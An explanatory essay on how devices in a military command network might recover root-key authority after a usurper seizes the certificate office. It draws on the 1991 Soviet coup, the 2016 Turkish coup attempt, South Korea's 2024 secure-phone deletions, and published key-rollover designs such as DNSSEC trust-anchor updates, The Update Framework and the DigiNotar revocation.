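A drone cannot distinguish a thief who has copied the root key from a usurper who runs the office that owns it, but the owner of a stolen key can disown it. Turner and colleagues wrote their advice on compromised certificate authorities after attackers targeted several public ones in 2011 and obtained fraudulent certificates in at least two of the attacks. Their remedy, which resembles the Department of Defense's, relies on the victim to warn its users, so it assumes that the victim wants them to know what has happened.

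Staff working for a usurper would have no such wish. They could publish lists on schedule, answer queries and insist that nobody had compromised their keys. They might be right in a narrow sense, since the keys would never have left the building. In *On the Risk of Misbehaving RPKI Authorities*, Cooper, Heilman and colleagues (2013) consider a similar situation, in which someone compromises the RPKI's authorities or compels them to misbehave. The RPKI's designers had assumed that the authorities were trustworthy and that attackers would target internet routing. Kent and Ma observe that outsiders often can't tell a change made under legal compulsion from a mistake or an attack, except by how long it lasts. An authority will presumably repair a mistake once it finds one, but if the law has compelled the change, they expect that "remediation will likely not be swift".

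Device owners have one remedy that doesn't need the authority's cooperation. They can remove its root key from their own equipment. A loyal unit with physical control of its drones might be able to do this, and the drones would then reject the usurper's orders. But each drone in the model fleet stores only one root key, so without a replacement it couldn't verify orders from the lawful government either.

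## What happened in past power struggles over military codes and channels?

There is no well-documented case of a usurper taking over a military certificate authority. The closest evidence comes from three power struggles in which people inside the state seized, or already ran, the equipment that carried orders. Soviet plotters cut off the president's nuclear command terminal in August 1991. Turkish officers sent coup orders over the army's own message system in July 2016. In South Korea, the president's security service ran the secure phones that he and senior officials used around his declaration of martial law in December 2024. Three days after the declaration, the service remotely deleted some of the accounts.

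None of these people had to break a code. All three bids for power failed, and most of the detail comes from the prosecutors and governments that prevailed, so it probably favours their view of events.

### Soviet Union, August 1991

In August 1991 a group of senior Soviet officials tried to remove President Mikhail Gorbachev while he was on holiday at Foros, in Crimea. They set up an Emergency Committee that had the vice president, Gennady Yanaev, as its figurehead and included the defence minister, Marshal Dmitri Yazov, and the chairman of the KGB, Vladimir Kryuchkov. The most detailed account of what happened to the nuclear command equipment is in a book by two prosecutors in the case. *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"* (Tsypkin, 2004) translates the book's main passages, including testimony from the officers on duty.

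Three people had terminals for authorising the use of nuclear weapons: the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff, the military's central command body. A central command post connected the terminals. Two operators and a signals officer watched over the president's terminal around the clock, in a guesthouse about 100 metres from his house. They took orders only from him, but the KGB controlled the government telephone lines they depended on, and KGB guards decided who came in and out.

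At 16:32 on 18 August, warning signals showed the crew that all their lines were dead. One radio telephone still reached a nearby government exchange, but the staff there could not connect them to Moscow. About eight minutes later a KGB general took the officer in charge, Lieutenant Colonel Vladimir Kirillov, to see General Valentin Varennikov, the commander of the ground forces and an active plotter. Varennikov told him that the communications centre should be off, that this would last 24 hours, and that the president knew about it. After 17:00 the exchange stopped answering. Kirillov asked the head of the KGB's bodyguard directorate what was going on and was told, "It's none of your business, keep on working."

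The officers who came to relieve the crew the next morning knew nothing of this, because their lodgings had no radio, television or telephone. A border guard colonel turned them away at the gate and gave them a transistor radio, on which they heard that Gorbachev was too ill to govern. They had reason to doubt it, since he was due to fly to Moscow that day and nobody had cancelled the flight.

In Moscow, Colonel Viktor Boldyrev, who ran the General Staff division responsible for the president's terminal, learned soon after 17:00 that the link had failed. According to The Moscow Times' *WHOSE NUCLEAR BUTTON?*, he asked someone to look into it and went home as usual. At 7:45 the next morning, a duty officer told him that a rock slide near Foros had damaged the cable. Boldyrev had already heard on the radio that a committee had taken power, which made him doubt that explanation. He began trying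 to reach the crew at about 8:00, more than 15 hours after the lines went dead. In the Hainan case, the controlling authorities replaced all but one of the exposed keys in roughly the same amount of time.

At 8:30 Boldyrev's superior ordered him to bring the terminal and its crew to Moscow, but Boldyrev had no working line to relay the order. The superior made a phone call, a deputy chairman of the KGB gave permission, and the telephones worked again. The duty crew left Gorbachev's residence by 14:00 and flew out at 19:40 in the president's plane. By then the terminal's memory was blank, which made it useless.

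Tsypkin reports that operators in Moscow then deactivated the other two terminals, which belonged to Yazov and to the chief of the General Staff, General Mikhail Moiseev. Moiseev gave a slightly different account in an interview soon after the coup, which The Moscow Times cites. He said he had changed the codes while Gorbachev was cut off, which made all three briefcases useless. He had an interest in claiming this. Gorbachev made him acting defence minister on 22 August, but he lost all his commands a day later, apparently on suspicion of having helped the plotters.

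Yanaev seems never to have had a terminal. Under the succession rules, a backup terminal would have gone to the vice president if the president died or left office, but only the military could activate it. Tsypkin found no evidence that it did. He thought several commanders in charge of strategic weapons doubted that the coup would last and feared what Gorbachev or Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president who led the resistance, would do to them afterwards.

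#### Could anyone have ordered a launch?

Boldyrev told the prosecutors that disconnecting the president's terminal disabled the whole command system for the strategic nuclear forces, but Yuri Maslyukov, who headed the commission supervising the defence industry, testified that the General Staff could launch a retaliatory strike without the president's authorisation.

Both men may have been right about different procedures. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter of a reference work on Russia's arsenal, describes two routes to a launch. In the normal one, the president, as supreme commander, sends a preliminary command that connects all the links of the system. The launch order can follow once the early-warning system has reported an attack. (For a first strike, the president and the defence minister would have to order staff to generate that report by hand.)

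The second route is a fallback for a country that has lost its leaders. A central or reserve command post can launch with its own codes, but only under three conditions:

- The equipment confirms that there is no contact with the supreme commander.
- Sensors detect nuclear explosions on the country's territory.
- The supreme commander has given permission in advance.

The plotters may have met the first condition themselves by cutting Gorbachev's lines. The second would have required a nuclear attack. None of the testimony that Tsypkin translated mentions Gorbachev giving the permission required by the third, so even Maslyukov's retaliatory strike might have been impossible under these rules. However, the chapter warns that almost nothing about the system is public, and it relies heavily on the work of one American specialist, Bruce Blair. An unnamed Western analyst told The Moscow Times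 that most of the weapons could physically be made ready to fire without political authorisation, which would mean that the rules worked only as long as the generals followed them.

Blair put more weight on people than on equipment. He appeared before a US Senate subcommittee in September 1991 with Gennady Pavlov, a Soviet specialist in nuclear targeting. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet ICBMs Called Secure During Coup* (1991), Pavlov said that the president, the defence minister and the chief of staff all had to authorise a strike, except in retaliation, and that the heads of the navy, the air force and the rocket forces also had to approve it. Blair added that these three chiefs had agreed among themselves to disobey any launch order from the plotters. He called it "unsettling" that so much had depended on the opposition of individual commanders. A Chicago Tribune report from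 the same period, which the blog Vukutu reproduces, cites Blair as saying that the head of the rocket forces ordered his mobile missiles back from the field to their bases, and that American intelligence overheard the order.

On 22 August the Los Angeles Times (1991) quoted experts who thought the plotters had probably obtained Gorbachev's codes. Gorbachev later assured the US senator Sam Nunn that the weapons had never been out of central control, but he had little way of knowing this because he had spent the coup under house arrest with his telephones cut off. According to a National Security Archive (2021) document collection, Nunn was not reassured and began work on the programme that later helped remove nuclear weapons from Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus.

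#### Orders to ordinary troops

The plotters had a much easier time with conventional forces. *Leading Plotters in the Armed Forces* (Foye, 1991) describes a coded directive that Yazov reportedly sent to army units at 4:30 on 19 August. It cancelled leave, put troops on alert and told them to cooperate with the KGB and the interior ministry. Yazov was the lawfully appointed defence minister and used his ministry's own channels, so no one needed to forge anything. Yurii Yashin, a deputy minister, said that the state of emergency surprised military leaders but that they at first carried out Yazov's orders.

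Yazov chaired a meeting of the high command on the morning of 21 August. By Yashin's account, the commanders asked Yazov to leave the Emergency Committee. At about 9:00 they ordered the troops to withdraw from Moscow. Foye notes that Yashin was clearly trying to deflect criticism from the army, so the commanders may have been less decisive than he made them sound. The officers who ran the command system had changed their minds, so nobody had to take it away from the plotters to undo their orders.

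### Turkey, July 2016

On the evening of 15 July 2016, a group of Turkish officers calling themselves the Peace at Home Council tried to overthrow the government. *The moment the coup attempt started to foil*, a Hürriyet Daily News column from shortly before the first anniversary, gives the official account of how they used the military's message system. They first seized the chief of the General Staff, General Hulusi Akar, and his deputy at the General Staff headquarters in Ankara. The two generals' office chiefs were part of the plot.

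The plotters sent three messages from headquarters to units across the country. All three carried the signature of Brigadier General Mehmet Partigöç, who directed personnel planning at headquarters.

| Time | Title | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 21:28 | Appointments | Gave the council's choices senior posts that other officers already held, and Partigöç a post that did not exist |
| 21:53 | Participations | Told units what to do in the coup |
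| 22:21 | Martial Law Directive | Announced that the council had taken power and ordered all units to apply martial law |

The messages were authentic in that they came over the real system from the real headquarters, but they broke the system's rules. Officers understood that a message with the highest priority level, "Thunderbolt", came from the chief of the General Staff or somebody acting for him. Partigöç's position did not allow him to use that level after working hours. The messages also referred to a "Chairman of the Council of Peace at Home" without giving a name or rank. The system delivered them anyway, which suggests that officers were expected to know the limit on priority levels and that the software did not enforce it.

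According to the column, General Ümit Dündar, who commanded the First Army in Istanbul, was the first commander to notice the inconsistency. He ordered that nobody obey the directive and tried to reach Akar and Akar's deputy, but the plotters were holding both at an air base outside Ankara. He then put loyal units on alert and was one of several generals who contacted President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan and the prime minister. The plotters' control of the military message system did not stop Erdoğan, who was on holiday on the Aegean coast, from telling the public to resist in a live video call on the private channel CNN Türk. He later flew to Istanbul after Dündar reported that the airport was secure.

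An unnamed high-ranking source told the newspaper that without the formal mistake, many units might have been deceived, at least at first. That is plausible, but the column doesn't report how many units received and disregarded the messages, or whether other commanders shared Dündar's doubts. Some may have waited to see who was winning.

A message system could have caught this mistake by refusing a priority level that the sender's post does not allow, just as a drone in the model fleet checks that the sender's certificate covers the type of order. But the plotters already had Akar's office and staff, so they might then have looked for a way to send under his name. A message with his name and the right priority would have passed the automatic check and given Dündar less reason for suspicion.

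#### Disputes over the official account

According to the official account, Akar was a hostage who refused to lead the coup, and the movement of the preacher Fethullah Gülen was behind it. The movement denies involvement. Some of Akar's former subordinates, now defendants, dispute the official account. The Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Erdoğan's coup crackdown remade Turkey* collects their testimony from 2025 and 2026. The Center is an advocacy group highly critical of Erdoğan, and the defendants have an obvious interest in shifting responsibility to Akar. Certified transcripts of their latest testimony are not public.

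The former manager of Akar's private office testified that nobody had detained Akar and that he kept giving orders through the night. Brigadier General Gökhan Şahin Sönmezateş, who admits leading the mission to seize Erdoğan, alleged that Akar and the heads of the services had joined the plan before some of them changed sides. The Center says that Akar has not responded to the specific allegations. Akar testified in 2018 in a closed session, and the judges excluded the defendants and their lawyers. In May 2026 the court refused to recall him.

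The trials have also drawn independent criticism. In 2024 the United Nations Working Group on Arbitrary Detention found the imprisonment of one alleged leader, the former air force commander Akın Öztürk, to be arbitrary, and noted that the authorities had disclosed only 101 of 319 hours of unedited footage from the air base. These findings concern due process, so they weaken the official evidence but don't show that the defendants' version is true.

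In 2019 the outlet Nordic Monitor published a police expert report on drafts of the martial law directive found at headquarters. According to the report, some drafts named Akar as president of the council, but the version the plotters sent did not. The plotters may have hoped to recruit him and removed his name when he refused, which fits the official account. If the defendants are right, he may instead have agreed and then withdrawn. Either way, the missing name that made the message look wrong could reflect their failure to win Akar's support, and not just careless drafting.

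Whether Akar was willing would change who counts as a plotter, but not whether the directive was lawful. If he had issued it willingly, it would have had the right signatory and priority level, but it would still have announced the seizure of an elected government.

### South Korea, December 2024

President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law on 3 December 2024. Lawmakers ended it within hours, as ICTJ's *South Korea's Supreme Court Upholds Prison Sentence for Yoon* (2026) recounts. By June 2026 courts had sentenced Yoon to life in prison for insurrection and his defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, to 30 years, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's ex-defense minister sentenced to 3 years in prison* (2026). Yoon was the lawful president when he declared martial law, so he does not fit the definition of a usurper, but the courts found that he had used his office to commit insurrection.

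The Presidential Security Service, which guards the president, also supplied secure phones to senior officials. The Asia Business Daily reports that, according to an indictment of several military commanders, the defence minister called the service's deputy chief on 2 December, before martial law, and asked for a spare secure phone with a user name such as "test". The service configured one and delivered it that evening. A phone in the "test" group could reach the president, the defence minister and the heads of the security service. The minister gave the phone that same evening to a former military intelligence commander, who was by then a civilian. Prosecutors say he used it to contact the minister secretly while in effect heading a unit that was to investigate alleged election fraud.

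In certificate terms, the service issued a working credential under a false name to someone with no official post. Anyone called from that phone had technical grounds to treat the call as genuine.

#### The deletion of 6 December

Three days after the declaration, the service remotely logged out the secure phones of Yoon, National Intelligence Service first deputy director Hong Jang-won, and the head of the Seoul police, which deleted the data on them. A police investigator later compared the effect to a factory reset, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Police Complete Acquisition of Secure Phone Server in Insurrection Case*. The police found signs of the deletion while analysing records from the service's server, and announced this the following May. They then obtained the server's data, including call records from March 2024 onwards, which had survived the wiping of the phones.

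The service had a familiar key-management reason for the deletion. The media had published an image of Hong's phone screen that showed the president's secure phone ID. But the phones also held traces of who had called whom around the declaration of martial law.

Prosecutors charged the head of the service, Park Jong-jun, with destroying evidence, and two courts reached opposite conclusions. The Seoul Central District Court acquitted him on 21 May 2026. Financial News' *Former PSS chief Park Jong-jun acquitted in first trial* (2026) reports that the judges saw the deletion as a security measure in line with the service's manual, and deleting the accounts as the most effective option its staff had considered. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Park Jongjun, Former Presidential Security Chief, Acquitted in First Trial*, the court noted that a working-level official had suggested the step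 and that Park had consulted the intelligence director. Park had also left other suspects' phone data alone, including the national police chief's.

The Seoul High Court overturned the acquittal on 14 October 2026, convicted Park on all counts and sentenced him to a year in prison. Lee Chang-hoon (이창훈, 2026) gives the fullest account of its reasoning in *'비화폰 증거인멸' 박종준 전 경호처장 2심서 징역 1년...1심 무죄 파기*. The judges found that Park knew, or could have expected, that officials had used the phones to communicate about martial law. After staff ran a test, a department head had told him that the step would delete the data. The court also found that the intelligence director had supplied a pretext by treating it as settled that Hong was missing and out of contact, and that Park had relied on this when he approved the deletion. It reduced the sentence partly because Park did not seem to have initiated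 the plan. No Supreme Court ruling had been reported by early December 2026.

The two courts disagreed mainly about what Park knew and intended. Examining the deletion command could not have settled this, because the command would have been the same whatever he knew or intended. One court acquitted him partly on evidence of restraint, and the other convicted him partly because an internal report had warned him what would happen.

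After martial law ended, Yoon instructed Park to carry out a broader deletion, of data belonging to people outside the service. The District Court found that Park effectively refused, saying that the data would disappear automatically. He also did not cooperate when his deputy asked him to delete military commanders' phone data. The Korea Times (2026) reports that an appeals court in April 2026 upheld Yoon's conviction for ordering the deletion of call logs belonging to the head of military counterintelligence and others. *South Korea top court upholds Yoon's 7-year sentence* (Kapoor, 2026) reports that the Supreme Court dismissed the appeals in July, leaving in place a seven-year sentence that also covered other offences. A custodian can evidently resist one improper request and approve another within days, so it is hard to predict from character or past conduct what key infrastructure staff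 would do.

### Comparing the three cases

| | Soviet Union | Turkey | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who held the channel | The KGB ran the president's lines; the General Staff ran the nuclear terminals | Plotters in the General Staff headquarters | The Presidential Security Service |
| How they used it | Isolated the president and his nuclear crew | Sent appointments and a martial law order | Issued a phone in a false name; deleted three users' data |
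| What revealed the irregularity | Dead lines, then a cover story at odds with the radio news | A priority level above the signatory's authority | Records on the server |
| What carried the correction | Agreement among senior commanders | Direct contact between generals and the government; commercial television | A decision by parliament, followed by police and court action |

The KGB and the Turkish plotters each had only one of the two powers distinguished in the model fleet, blocking and publishing. The KGB could silence the president but could not use his terminal to command the missiles. The Turkish plotters could send orders to every unit but could not stop loyal generals and politicians from reaching each other or the public. In both countries, the lack of the other power helped to defeat the coup. South Korea's security service could both issue and cancel access to its phones, but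 it did not control parliament or the courts, which did not need those phones to act.

Abuse was hardest to detect when it looked like routine work. Kirillov's crew knew at once that something was wrong, and Dündar noticed the faulty messages the evening they arrived. The South Korean deletion looked like a normal response to a leak, and the police did not announce that they had found it until more than five months later. The conviction came 22 months after the deletion. A usurper who revoked loyal officers' certificates one at a time, with a plausible reason for each, might also go unnoticed for longer than the 30 days a certificate lasts in the model fleet.

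In the Soviet and Turkish cases, the correction was information that persuaded people. Dündar and the Soviet service chiefs could weigh a news report, a colleague's assurance or an odd signature and decide to disobey, which a drone that checks only signatures and dates cannot do. Nobody had to install new keys in equipment whose custodians refused to cooperate. Gorbachev's terminal came back into use when he returned to Moscow in the early hours of 22 August, after the coup had collapsed and the General Staff was again willing to connect him. If the plotters had held on for months, the lawful side would have faced a much harder technical problem, and none of these cases shows how to solve it.

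In response to the 1991 coup attempt, Yeltsin split up the KGB and gave government communications and the protection of leaders to separate agencies. By 2004 a single protection service that answered only to the president controlled both, though as far as Tsypkin could tell, the nuclear command system had not changed. Having one such service makes it harder for plotters to isolate a president. South Korea's presidential security service also handled both the president's protection and his secure phones. Its guards illegally resisted the investigators who came to arrest Yoon after his impeachment.

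## Can a device replace its root key without the current holder's consent?

Most devices accept a new root key over a network only if the holder of the current key has signed it. If a usurper holds the current key, the lawful government therefore can't replace it over a network on those devices without the usurper's signature.

Software projects have faced the same difficulty with ordinary intruders. In August 2008, someone broke into the server that signed software for Fedora, a Linux operating system. Fedora then sent users a new key in a package signed with the old one. In *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems*, Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues (2010) judged this insecure, because an intruder who had the old key could have sent users a rogue replacement in the same way. At about the same time, an intruder at Red Hat, another Linux supplier, signed malicious software, although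 the company believed that the key had never left its protective hardware. Samuel and colleagues treat this as equivalent to stealing the key. The same applies to a usurper who commands the signing staff.

Reddy and Wallace require any system for managing root keys to let the owner recover from the theft or loss of a root private key, including the one that manages all the others, without setting up every device again. Three published designs partly meet this requirement. They were designed for theft and accidents, so any conclusion about usurpers is an inference from their rules.

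### A recovery key beside the top-level key

In the protocol by Housley and colleagues, a device's record of its top-level key, which outranks all its other keys, can contain two public keys. The operational key is for everyday use and can sign any instruction. The recovery key, which the protocol calls the contingency key, can sign only a replacement for the top-level key. Its holders should use it once, in a message that also installs a new recovery key.

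The device stores the recovery public key in encrypted form and does not have the means to decrypt it. This presumably stops anyone who opens a captured device from studying the key for weaknesses years before its owners need it. A recovery works as follows:

1. The custodians of the recovery private key write an update that contains a new operational key and a new, encrypted recovery key.
2. They give the message the sequence number zero, sign it with the recovery private key, and attach the key that decrypts the stored recovery public key.
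3. The device checks that the message is addressed to it. The custodians can address all devices, a named group, or a list of serial numbers.
4. The device decrypts its stored recovery key and verifies the signature with it directly. It does not accept a chain of certificates in place of this signature.
5. The device installs the new top-level key. If the custodians have set a flag in the message, it also deletes every other root key it stores.
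6. The device sends back a confirmation, which it signs if it can.

Ordinary instructions carry a running number, and a device rejects any instruction whose number is not higher than the last one from the same signer. Custodians outside a captured office might not know the last number, but they don't need it because the recovery instruction uses zero instead. They also need no signature, password or record from the current holder. The lawful side can therefore replace the top-level key without the usurper's consent on a device that still has its original recovery key.

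The option to delete all other root keys is useful because a usurper might have installed extra ones to regain access later. Using it would also delete keys that loyal forces need, such as those for checking allied certificates, and somebody would have to reinstall them.

### When the usurper updates first

The holder of the operational key can sign the same kind of update, but the protocol's text is inconsistent about whether the update must also replace the recovery key. The introduction states that "both public keys will be replaced" whenever the top-level key changes. The detailed description says the message replaces the operational key and, optionally, the recovery key.

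If every update replaces both keys, the usurper's first update removes the lawful recovery key, even if the usurper doesn't know it exists. If replacing the recovery key is optional, an informed usurper, who writes the update message, would include a new one. A careless usurper might leave it out, and the result would then depend on how the manufacturer built the device. The recovery key is attached to the record of the top-level key, so a device that replaces the whole record would lose it, while a device that changes only the items included in the message would keep it. The inconsistency could therefore save the lawful government only if the usurper made a mistake.

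Leaving an old recovery key in place could also let someone who had recorded a recovery message send it again years later and reinstate an operational key that the rightful owners had since withdrawn. Recovery messages always have the number zero, so a device could not recognise an old one by its number. Replacing the recovery key after each use prevents this attack.

Once the usurper has replaced the recovery key, the device returns an error to the custodians' message because the decryption key they supply does not fit the value it now stores. Reddy and Wallace describe an accidental version of this, in which a manager delegates all its powers and the delegate then removes the manager from the devices. They warn that recovery may require setting up every affected device from the beginning.

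The outcome on each device depends on whose message arrives first. Suppose the drones of the model fleet have a top-level key of this kind, with a recovery key. The usurper takes over at midnight and sends an update at 01:00, which the 900 drones in contact install. The custodians hear of the takeover at 06:00, agree on what has happened, and sign their message at noon. Their message works only on the 100 drones that were out of contact, and only on those it reaches before the usurper's update does.

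The usurper chooses when to act and needs to control only one office, while the usurper's opponents have to notice, agree and assemble. The General Staff's slow reaction in Moscow in 1991 suggests that this can take many hours.

Officials plotting a coup could even act months in advance if they had access to the operational key. They could issue what looked like a routine replacement of the top-level key, with a recovery key they had generated themselves. Housley and colleagues list the end of a key's planned life and a transfer of control to another authority among the normal reasons for such a replacement. The lawful custodians would find out only if they checked. The protocol allows devices to report which keys they store, so custodians could compare the encrypted value on a sample of devices with their own copy after every routine change.

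The design is stronger against a thief than against a usurper. A thief who wants to keep reading or forging messages unnoticed has a reason not to replace the keys, because the owner would notice as soon as its own instructions failed. The risk of being noticed doesn't deter a usurper who has already announced the takeover.

### Keys that only their holders can revoke

The second design comes from the internet's Domain Name System, which translates names such as those of websites into numerical addresses. The computers that look up names are called resolvers, and some of them check signatures on the answers, starting from root keys in their memory. StJohns (2007), in *Automated Updates of DNS Security (DNSSEC) Trust Anchors*, specifies how resolvers can update those keys without human help. The owner keeps several root keys, and a signature from any one of them is enough. Two rules protect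 them from each other:

- **Revocation.** A key can be revoked only with its own private half. The revocation takes effect immediately and is permanent. A key that merely disappears from the owner's published list stays valid.
- **Waiting.** A resolver does not trust a new key for at least 30 days after first seeing it on a validly signed list. If the resolver sees a valid list without the key during that time, it stops the clock and starts again from zero the next time the key appears.

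Suppose the owner has keys A and B, and a thief copies B. The thief can revoke B but not A. The thief can also publish a new key, C, but resolvers will not trust it for 30 days. Within that time, the owner uses its own copy of B to revoke B and adds a replacement, D. If B was the only key used to validate C, resolvers then abandon C. StJohns concludes that an owner can recover as long as one key remains uncompromised. If every key is compromised, somebody has to update every resolver by hand or by another route outside the system.

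The guarantee is weaker when someone captures a key instead of copying it. Suppose the usurper holds the operational key, A, and loyal custodians keep a stand-by key, B, in a safe elsewhere. The usurper can't revoke B, but if the usurper has every copy of A, the custodians can't revoke A. Either side can try to add a new key, but the other can block it by making sure the device receives a valid list without that key every few weeks. A device that receives lists from both sides would keep trusting A and B indefinitely. If the model fleet worked like this, the drones would take orders from both the loyal commander and the usurper's general.

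Staff at a loyal backup site with a copy of A could sign a single revocation, and the usurper could not reverse it on any device that had received it. The waiting rule protects some devices less than others. StJohns acknowledges that a resolver has only the information it receives. An attacker who controls its connection can therefore hide the owner's lists for 30 days and get a new key accepted. A device that rarely connects might receive the attacker's list just twice, once at the start of the period and once after the end, and accept the key.

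The stand-by key also suits a recovery scheme. It signs nothing in normal operation, so its owner can lock it away or divide it among several people.

### Signatures from the old holders and the new

The Update Framework is a published specification for delivering software updates securely, and it developed from the work of Samuel and colleagues. Here the root is a group of keys, a certain number of which must sign together. A device leaves the factory with a numbered root file that lists the keys and the number of signatures required. Replacing the group takes four steps:

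1. The key holders write a new file with the next number and the new list of keys.
2. Enough holders of keys on the old list sign it to meet the old requirement.
3. Enough holders of keys on the new list sign it to meet the new requirement.
4. The device checks both sets of signatures and confirms that the number is exactly one higher than that of the file it has. It then looks for a still newer file and repeats the process until there is none.

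If the first file requires two signatures and the second requires three, the second needs at least two from keys on the first file's list and at least three from keys on its own list. The old signatures show that the existing holders agree to the change, and the new ones presumably show that the new holders have their private keys. A radio that has spent five years in a warehouse can catch up by going through the files in order.

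This design relies on the old holders' consent, but no holder can give or refuse it alone. If a usurper captures fewer keys than the old list requires, and enough of the other holders are free and loyal, those holders can publish a new list that omits the captured keys. The number of keys and the choice of holders depend on how control should be divided.

If the usurper captures enough of the old keys to meet the requirement, they can sign a new file that lists only their own keys, and devices will accept it as a proper succession. The lawful holders can then no longer sign a file that devices will accept. In this case, The Update Framework prescribes an update by a route outside the system. It also advises the owner to assume that the attacker has installed malicious software on the affected machines, and warns that "safely recovering from it is nearly impossible".

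If fire, flight or deliberate destruction leaves too few of the old keys to meet the requirement, nobody, lawful or not, can replace the root over the network. Once the root file expires, a device stops accepting updates and reports a possible attack. The specification leaves the device's next step to the surrounding software. Loyal holders who expect capture might therefore be able to deny the usurper a new root by destroying their keys, but this would also stop updates for everyone once the current root file expired.

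*The issue of Root key loss and trust chain reconstruction* (Xu, 2023), by an engineer working on car software, describes an attacker who obtains the root key and publishes root file number 4, which vehicles install along with malicious software. The manufacturer then publishes a correct file number 4, but the vehicles ignore it because they already have a file with that number. They also reject the manufacturer's number 5 because it isn't signed with the keys in the attacker's number 4. The manufacturer would have to recall the vehicles, which Xu called unacceptable for a company with millions of them.

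Xu proposed that vehicles should be able to erase their later root files and start again from number 1. Justin Cappos, a designer of the framework, objected that the keys in the first file would then stay powerful for ever. Owners have often discovered later that an old key was weak or accidentally exposed, and anyone who obtained enough of the keys in the first file could take over every vehicle. Cappos added that he had not heard of such a theft. He wrote that most organisations have about five root keys, require two or three signatures, and keep the keys on separate hardware in places such as safes. Those precautions work against burglars and hackers, but they would do less against someone who can order the safes opened.

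### DigiNotar, 2011

In 2011, a compromised root certificate lost its authority within days, without its holder's signature. It belonged to DigiNotar, a Dutch company, and all the major web browsers had trusted it. That summer an intruder broke into the company's systems and issued more than 500 fraudulent certificates, including one for Google's sites. According to Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated, somebody used that certificate to intercept connections from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran.

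DigiNotar discovered the break-in in July and revoked the false certificates it found, but did not warn the public. The case came to light in late August, when an Iranian user reported that Chrome had rejected a false certificate for a Google site. Chrome rejected it because Google had built the expected keys for its own sites into the browser. Revoking individual certificates could not solve the problem, because the intruder had tampered with DigiNotar's records and nobody could list everything the intruder had signed.

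Google, Mozilla and Microsoft instead updated their software to stop trusting DigiNotar's root. They could do this without DigiNotar's consent because they controlled the lists of trusted roots in their own products and signed changes to those lists with their own keys. At first some of them exempted certificates that DigiNotar had issued under the Dutch government's separate root, which the government itself was using. They withdrew the exemption in early September, after the government had stopped vouching for the company. Microsoft delayed its update in the Netherlands by a week, at the government's request, to give public bodies time to replace their certificates. DigiNotar went bankrupt later that month.

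A military version of this remedy would require the body that controls the list of roots in each device to be out of the usurper's reach. In the terms of Housley and colleagues, the certificate authority would hold only an identity key, and a different institution would hold the top-level key above it. The US Defense Department's public arrangements for office computers separate these roles less. Its InstallRoot tool adds and removes root certificates on Windows workstations and servers according to signed messages in the same protocol's format. By default, it fetches these messages from a site of the Defense Information Systems Agency, which also runs the department's lower certificate authorities. According to DoD PKE's *InstallRoot 5.6 User Guide* (2023), an administrator who does not yet have the department's root is supposed to check its digest by telephoning the department's own certificate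 staff.

Local administrators can still use the tool to uninstall a root certificate, cancel a subscription to a group of certificates, or direct the tool to their own server. A loyal headquarters could therefore stop its office computers from trusting a captured certificate authority. The published documents do not establish whether the crew of a drone or a missile battery could do the same.

### A key that the operational key cannot overwrite

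| Design | Who can install a new root | If a usurper holds the operational keys and acts first | What the lawful side can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery key beside the top-level key | Holder of either key, at once | The recovery key is gone | Recover devices the usurper has not reached; repair the rest by hand |
| Self-revocation and a 30-day wait | Holder of any current key, after the wait | The stand-by key survives | Keep its own key working, but remove the usurper's only with a copy of it |
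| Old and new signatures together | Enough old holders and enough new ones | Devices follow the usurper if enough old keys are captured | Repair by hand |
| List under separate control, as with DigiNotar | Whoever signs changes to the list | No effect, unless the usurper also controls the list | Remove the captured root from every device that gets updates |

A recovery key is reliable after a takeover only if it can remove the operational key and no instruction signed with the operational key can replace, delete or disable the recovery key. The recovery key described by Housley and colleagues can remove the operational key but does not survive an update from that key's holder. StJohns's stand-by key survives but cannot remove the operational key. The browser makers' keys met both conditions in the DigiNotar case.

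The simplest change to the first design would be a rule that only the recovery key can authorise its own replacement. The operational office could then renew its own key as often as it liked without changing the recovery key. This would depart from the published protocol, or at least from the sentence that says every update replaces both keys. The office would also be unable to cancel a leaked recovery key, even in peacetime with everyone loyal.

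But the rule would be part of the device's firmware, which the holder of the top-level operational key can replace. A usurper who discovered that the drones protected their recovery key could send them firmware without the rule. The device therefore also has to protect the code that enforces the rule.

### Naming the next key in advance

*Hash Of Root Key Certificate Extension* (Housley, 2019) describes a method close to what is needed, although it is meant for replacing a root key in an orderly way at the end of its life. Before deploying the first root certificate, the authority generates two key pairs. It puts the first public key in the certificate, along with a digest of the second public key. The digest commits the authority to a specific successor key without revealing it.

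The authority later publishes a second root certificate, signed with the second private key. A device computes the digest of the new public key and compares it with the digest in the root certificate it already has. If they match and the signature is valid, the device adds the new root. These checks do not involve the first private key. The second certificate contains the digest of a third key, so the authority can repeat the process indefinitely.

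Suppose that the certificate office holds the first private key and an independent custodian holds the second. A usurper who seizes the office can sign command certificates but cannot use this method to install a root of their own, because the digest of any key other than the successor would not match. The custodian can release the successor at any time and does not have to act before the usurper does, provided that the device has no other way of changing its roots and nobody can change the firmware that makes the comparison.

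Two details would have to change for use after a coup. In an orderly change, a device may keep the old root for a while so that existing certificates continue to work, but after a takeover it would have to drop that root immediately. Housley also assumes that one organisation holds both keys, and tells it to make a secure backup of the second. If that key is lost or an advance in code-breaking defeats it, the authority remains committed to a successor it can't use and has to install a new root in every device as it did the first time.

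### Keys fixed in hardware

A manufacturer can make a key impossible to overwrite by storing it in memory that can be written only once. Many commercial processors already contain a digest of a public key in fuses that the manufacturer burns during production. They also have a short program in permanent memory that runs whenever the power comes on and checks the firmware's signature before starting it. A military device could have a second fixed digest, for a recovery key. On start-up, the permanent program would look for a recovery message and verify it. If the message was genuine, the program would install a new root key and known-good firmware before any of the usurper's software ran.

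A fixed key would have solved Xu's problem, since it provides a starting point that no later update can erase. But Cappos's objection also applies. A drone or radio may be in service for 20 or 30 years, and its owner cannot replace a fixed key if it leaks in year three or its algorithm fails in year fifteen. The Update Framework's *Security* page gives the opposite principle, that trust should expire if nobody renews it.

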